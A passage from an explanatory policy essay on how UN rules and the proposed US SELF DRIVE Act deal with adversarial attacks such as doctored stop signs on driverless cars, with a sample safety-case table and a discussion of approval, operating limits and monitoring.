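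The rules set few fixed tests. In March, a Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to session records in *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Assessors can run their own tests to confirm the company's claims. Draft guidance summarised by the website allows these tests inside, at the edge of or outside the car's operational design domain, so an assessor would seem free to try a stickered sign.

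The rules treat attacks mainly as a matter of cybersecurity. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists cybersecurity and safeguards against foreseeable misuse among the requirements. Its example of a safeguard is disabling the manual controls while the system drives. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security products, describes cybersecurity under the new rules as a duty for the whole life of the vehicle, in line with Regulation 155. The earlier doubt about whether an altered road sign counts as a cyberattack therefore applies here too.

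The guidance on monitoring may leave the same gap. A July proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would delete an entry for manipulation of the channel that controls the driving system. It would also make companies report any cybersecurity threat to a "safety relevant ECU" (electronic control unit). A company whose cars had driven past a doctored sign without hitting anything could reasonably think it had nothing to report under that heading.

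The general safety requirement is a better basis for dealing with attacks. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, who would stop at a stop sign with stickers on it but might not stop if somebody had stolen the sign. The comparison therefore identifies attacks that fool only machines, without anyone having to decide whether they count as cybersecurity. However, draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats the careful driver as a general concept and leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies the concept. A manufacturer could get around the requirement by arguing that its cars are so much safer overall that their vulnerability to certain stickers doesn't matter.

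Regulators know the rules are unfinished. The UK points out that Regulation 185 contains requirements with no matching provision for assessing them. Japan wants to consider special requirements for end-to-end networks, because investigators may not be able to find out why one made a mistake. The UN forum is due to adopt the guidance in March 2027, and the drafting group has until January 2029 to propose amendments. In GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), the UK notes that the cybersecurity rule requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers but not from the companies that operate the cars. Someone who broke into a taxi operator's computers might be able to send the cars unauthorised requests.

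A separate UN regulation covers driver assistance. Its introduction, on EUR-Lex, accepts that such a system may not always obey traffic rules, and says the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". So if a Level 2 car misreads a doctored sign, the driver is expected to brake under these rules, although the introduction also warns about overreliance.

### The United States

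No US federal safety standard deals specifically with automated driving systems. A company can sell or operate a driverless car that meets the ordinary standards for brakes, lights and so on without showing NHTSA any evidence about the car's software. States can add their own conditions, as California does with its permits.

NHTSA's main power is the recall, which doesn't require an injury. Waymo knew of no collisions when it recalled its cars over how they behaved around school buses. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix a security flaw after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, although no criminal was known to have done so. If researchers showed that an ordinary printed pattern made a robotaxi run stop signs, NHTSA would have good grounds to call it a safety defect. But someone has to find the defect first, and outsiders can't easily test a robotaxi.

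The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill Representative Bob Latta introduced in Congress in February, would require more. It would forbid companies to sell an automated driving system without a safety case showing that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". The case would have to include the company's hazard analyses, its test results and the criteria it used to judge them. By September 2027, NHTSA would have to issue a standard requiring a safety case for each version of the system, so a company could not rely indefinitely on the case for an old release.

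The bill is narrower on attacks. It requires a cybersecurity plan that covers "cyber attacks, unauthorized intrusions, and false vehicle control commands", none of which naturally describes a sign with stickers. Other parts fit better. The system must be able to obey traffic laws and to detect any object likely to be present that matters to its driving. Whether a doctored sign is "likely to be present" is debatable, but a stop sign certainly is. (The bill could also do with proofreading. It twice refers readers to paragraph 5 for the list of abilities a system must have, and the list is in paragraph 4.)

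The most serious criticism is that nobody outside the company would have to read the safety case before the cars went on the road. The company would hand it over only if NHTSA asked. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the January draft, confirms that the bill requires no advance approval. It adds that words such as "sufficient" and "appropriately" are not objective, so NHTSA could have trouble enforcing them against a company that disagreed. A state could no longer ban the sale of a system once its maker had "developed" a safety case, even if no official had looked at it. Sidley thinks states might still be able to revoke an operating licence.

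Defenders of the bill can reply that the US already uses self-certification for every other part of a car, and that a written safety case gives investigators something to hold the company to after a crash. That is a real improvement on having no safety case. But self-certification works best when a standard sets a measurable test, such as a stopping distance, that anyone can repeat on a purchased car. An argument about software is much harder to check from outside, and a company that has overlooked an attack will also have left it out of its safety case.

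The data provisions in the January draft have more obvious benefits. Companies would report serious crashes to a national database and, for at least five years, report every quarter how many miles their systems had driven. This would supply mileage figures that most companies now keep private. The reports would not cover a car that failed to obey a doctored sign but did not crash.

The bill's prospects are poor without changes. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* reports that it passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11, with every Democrat against, and that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called it "deeply flawed legislation". *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that it had still not won bipartisan support by June. Despite the article's title, the framework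 for trucks had passed only a House committee, though by 62 votes to 2. The truck bill would also require a safety case showing that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver.

NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters, including one on safety cases and one on work zones, but none on cybersecurity or attacks.

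### What a safety case could say about attacks

Most of these rules depend on a safety case, and this sketch shows what the relevant part of one might look like. Each row contains a claim about the whole car rather than a neural network.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stops at a permanent stop sign whatever is stuck on it | Test drives with camera detection of signs switched off, so that only the map can make the car stop | The map may be wrong or out of date | A change to the map or planner; repeated disagreement between camera and map at one junction |
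| The car stops for a temporary sign or a school bus's stop arm with stickers on it | Test drives with known attacks and with new ones that experts design for this network | Patterns nobody has tried | Any update to the network; a newly published attack |
| The car brakes for a pedestrian whose clothes hide them from the cameras | Test drives with camera detection of people switched off | Someone may attack the lidar as well | A new lidar model; a near miss that the cameras didn't register |
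| A fake object doesn't make the car stop in a fast lane | Tests with false detections added to one sensor's data | Caution about real objects makes some false stops unavoidable | Several unexplained stops at the same place |

The evidence for the permanent sign is much stronger than the evidence for the temporary one. With camera detection switched off, the car gets no help at all from the network, so the test covers every pattern that could hide the sign, including those nobody has invented. By the 3/n rule, 300 such approaches without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the car fails less than 1% of the time in those conditions. (An attack that makes the camera report a speed limit instead of nothing needs its own test, in which engineers feed in that false report.)

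For the temporary sign, 300 successful approaches would support the same figure only for the patterns tested. Even many more approaches with those patterns would provide little evidence about a new one. An honest developer would state this limit in the safety case and also rely on another measure, such as having the car slow down wherever the map shows roadworks or a school.

An attack on a car's neural network could also defeat the map meant to serve as a safeguard. If a company updates its maps automatically from its cars' cameras, and enough cars misread a doctored sign, the updates could eventually remove that sign from the map. A reviewer might miss this because the safety case presents the map and the camera as separate protections. One remedy is to have a person confirm the removal of any stop sign.

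### Should unproven robustness hold up approval?

Requiring makers to prove that no altered input can fool their driverless cars before a regulator approves them would amount to a ban. Nobody can provide such a proof, because certified robustness covers only small or tightly defined alterations. The argument for the requirement is that a regulator has the most influence over a company at approval, and that one weakness could affect thousands of cars at once. But a ban would give up the reduction in injury crashes to prevent attacks that nobody is known to have made.

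It is much more reasonable to refuse approval to a company that hasn't analysed such attacks or can't show how the whole car responds to them. UNECE's cybersecurity regulation already requires refusal when a manufacturer skips the risk assessment or the tests. Any competent company can do this work, and requiring it would have caught a car that depended entirely on one camera network at junctions.

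Limiting where and how the cars drive, as California did with its freeway ban, is more flexible. But a regulator would need different limits for attacks than for snow or roadworks, because an attacker can choose any place the cars go. A limit helps most when it restores a second source of information or leaves the car more room to stop. For example, a regulator could let a camera-only car cross junctions only where a checked map records the signs, or cap its speed near schools. These limits make trips somewhat slower, but the regulator can lift them as the evidence improves.

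Monitoring is attractive because it costs little and doesn't require anyone to guess how often people will attack. But its value depends on how fast the company reacts. In the earlier example of a hundred doctored signs, each hour of delay would mean two or three more injury crashes. Regulation 155 requires companies to monitor continually but to report to the authority only once a year, unless circumstances require more frequent reports, so the company would have to act long before a regulator heard about the attack. If companies look only for crashes and break-ins, their first warning will be an injury. Recording junctions where the camera's reading doesn't match the map could reveal a doctored sign before anyone is hurt.

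Monitoring alone would be inadequate for a car with only one safeguard, because some people would get hurt before it worked. For a car with several, it is probably enough if the company has shown a regulator that it can stop its fleet within minutes. The best policy is therefore to approve cars that pass their makers' tests with the relevant network switched off or producing false outputs, restrict those that fail to places where the failure would do little harm, and require every company to report mismatches between sensors and maps as well as crashes. An authority could require most of this under the UN rules. In the US, NHTSA would have to wait for a new law or standard, or for a defect that justifies a recall.
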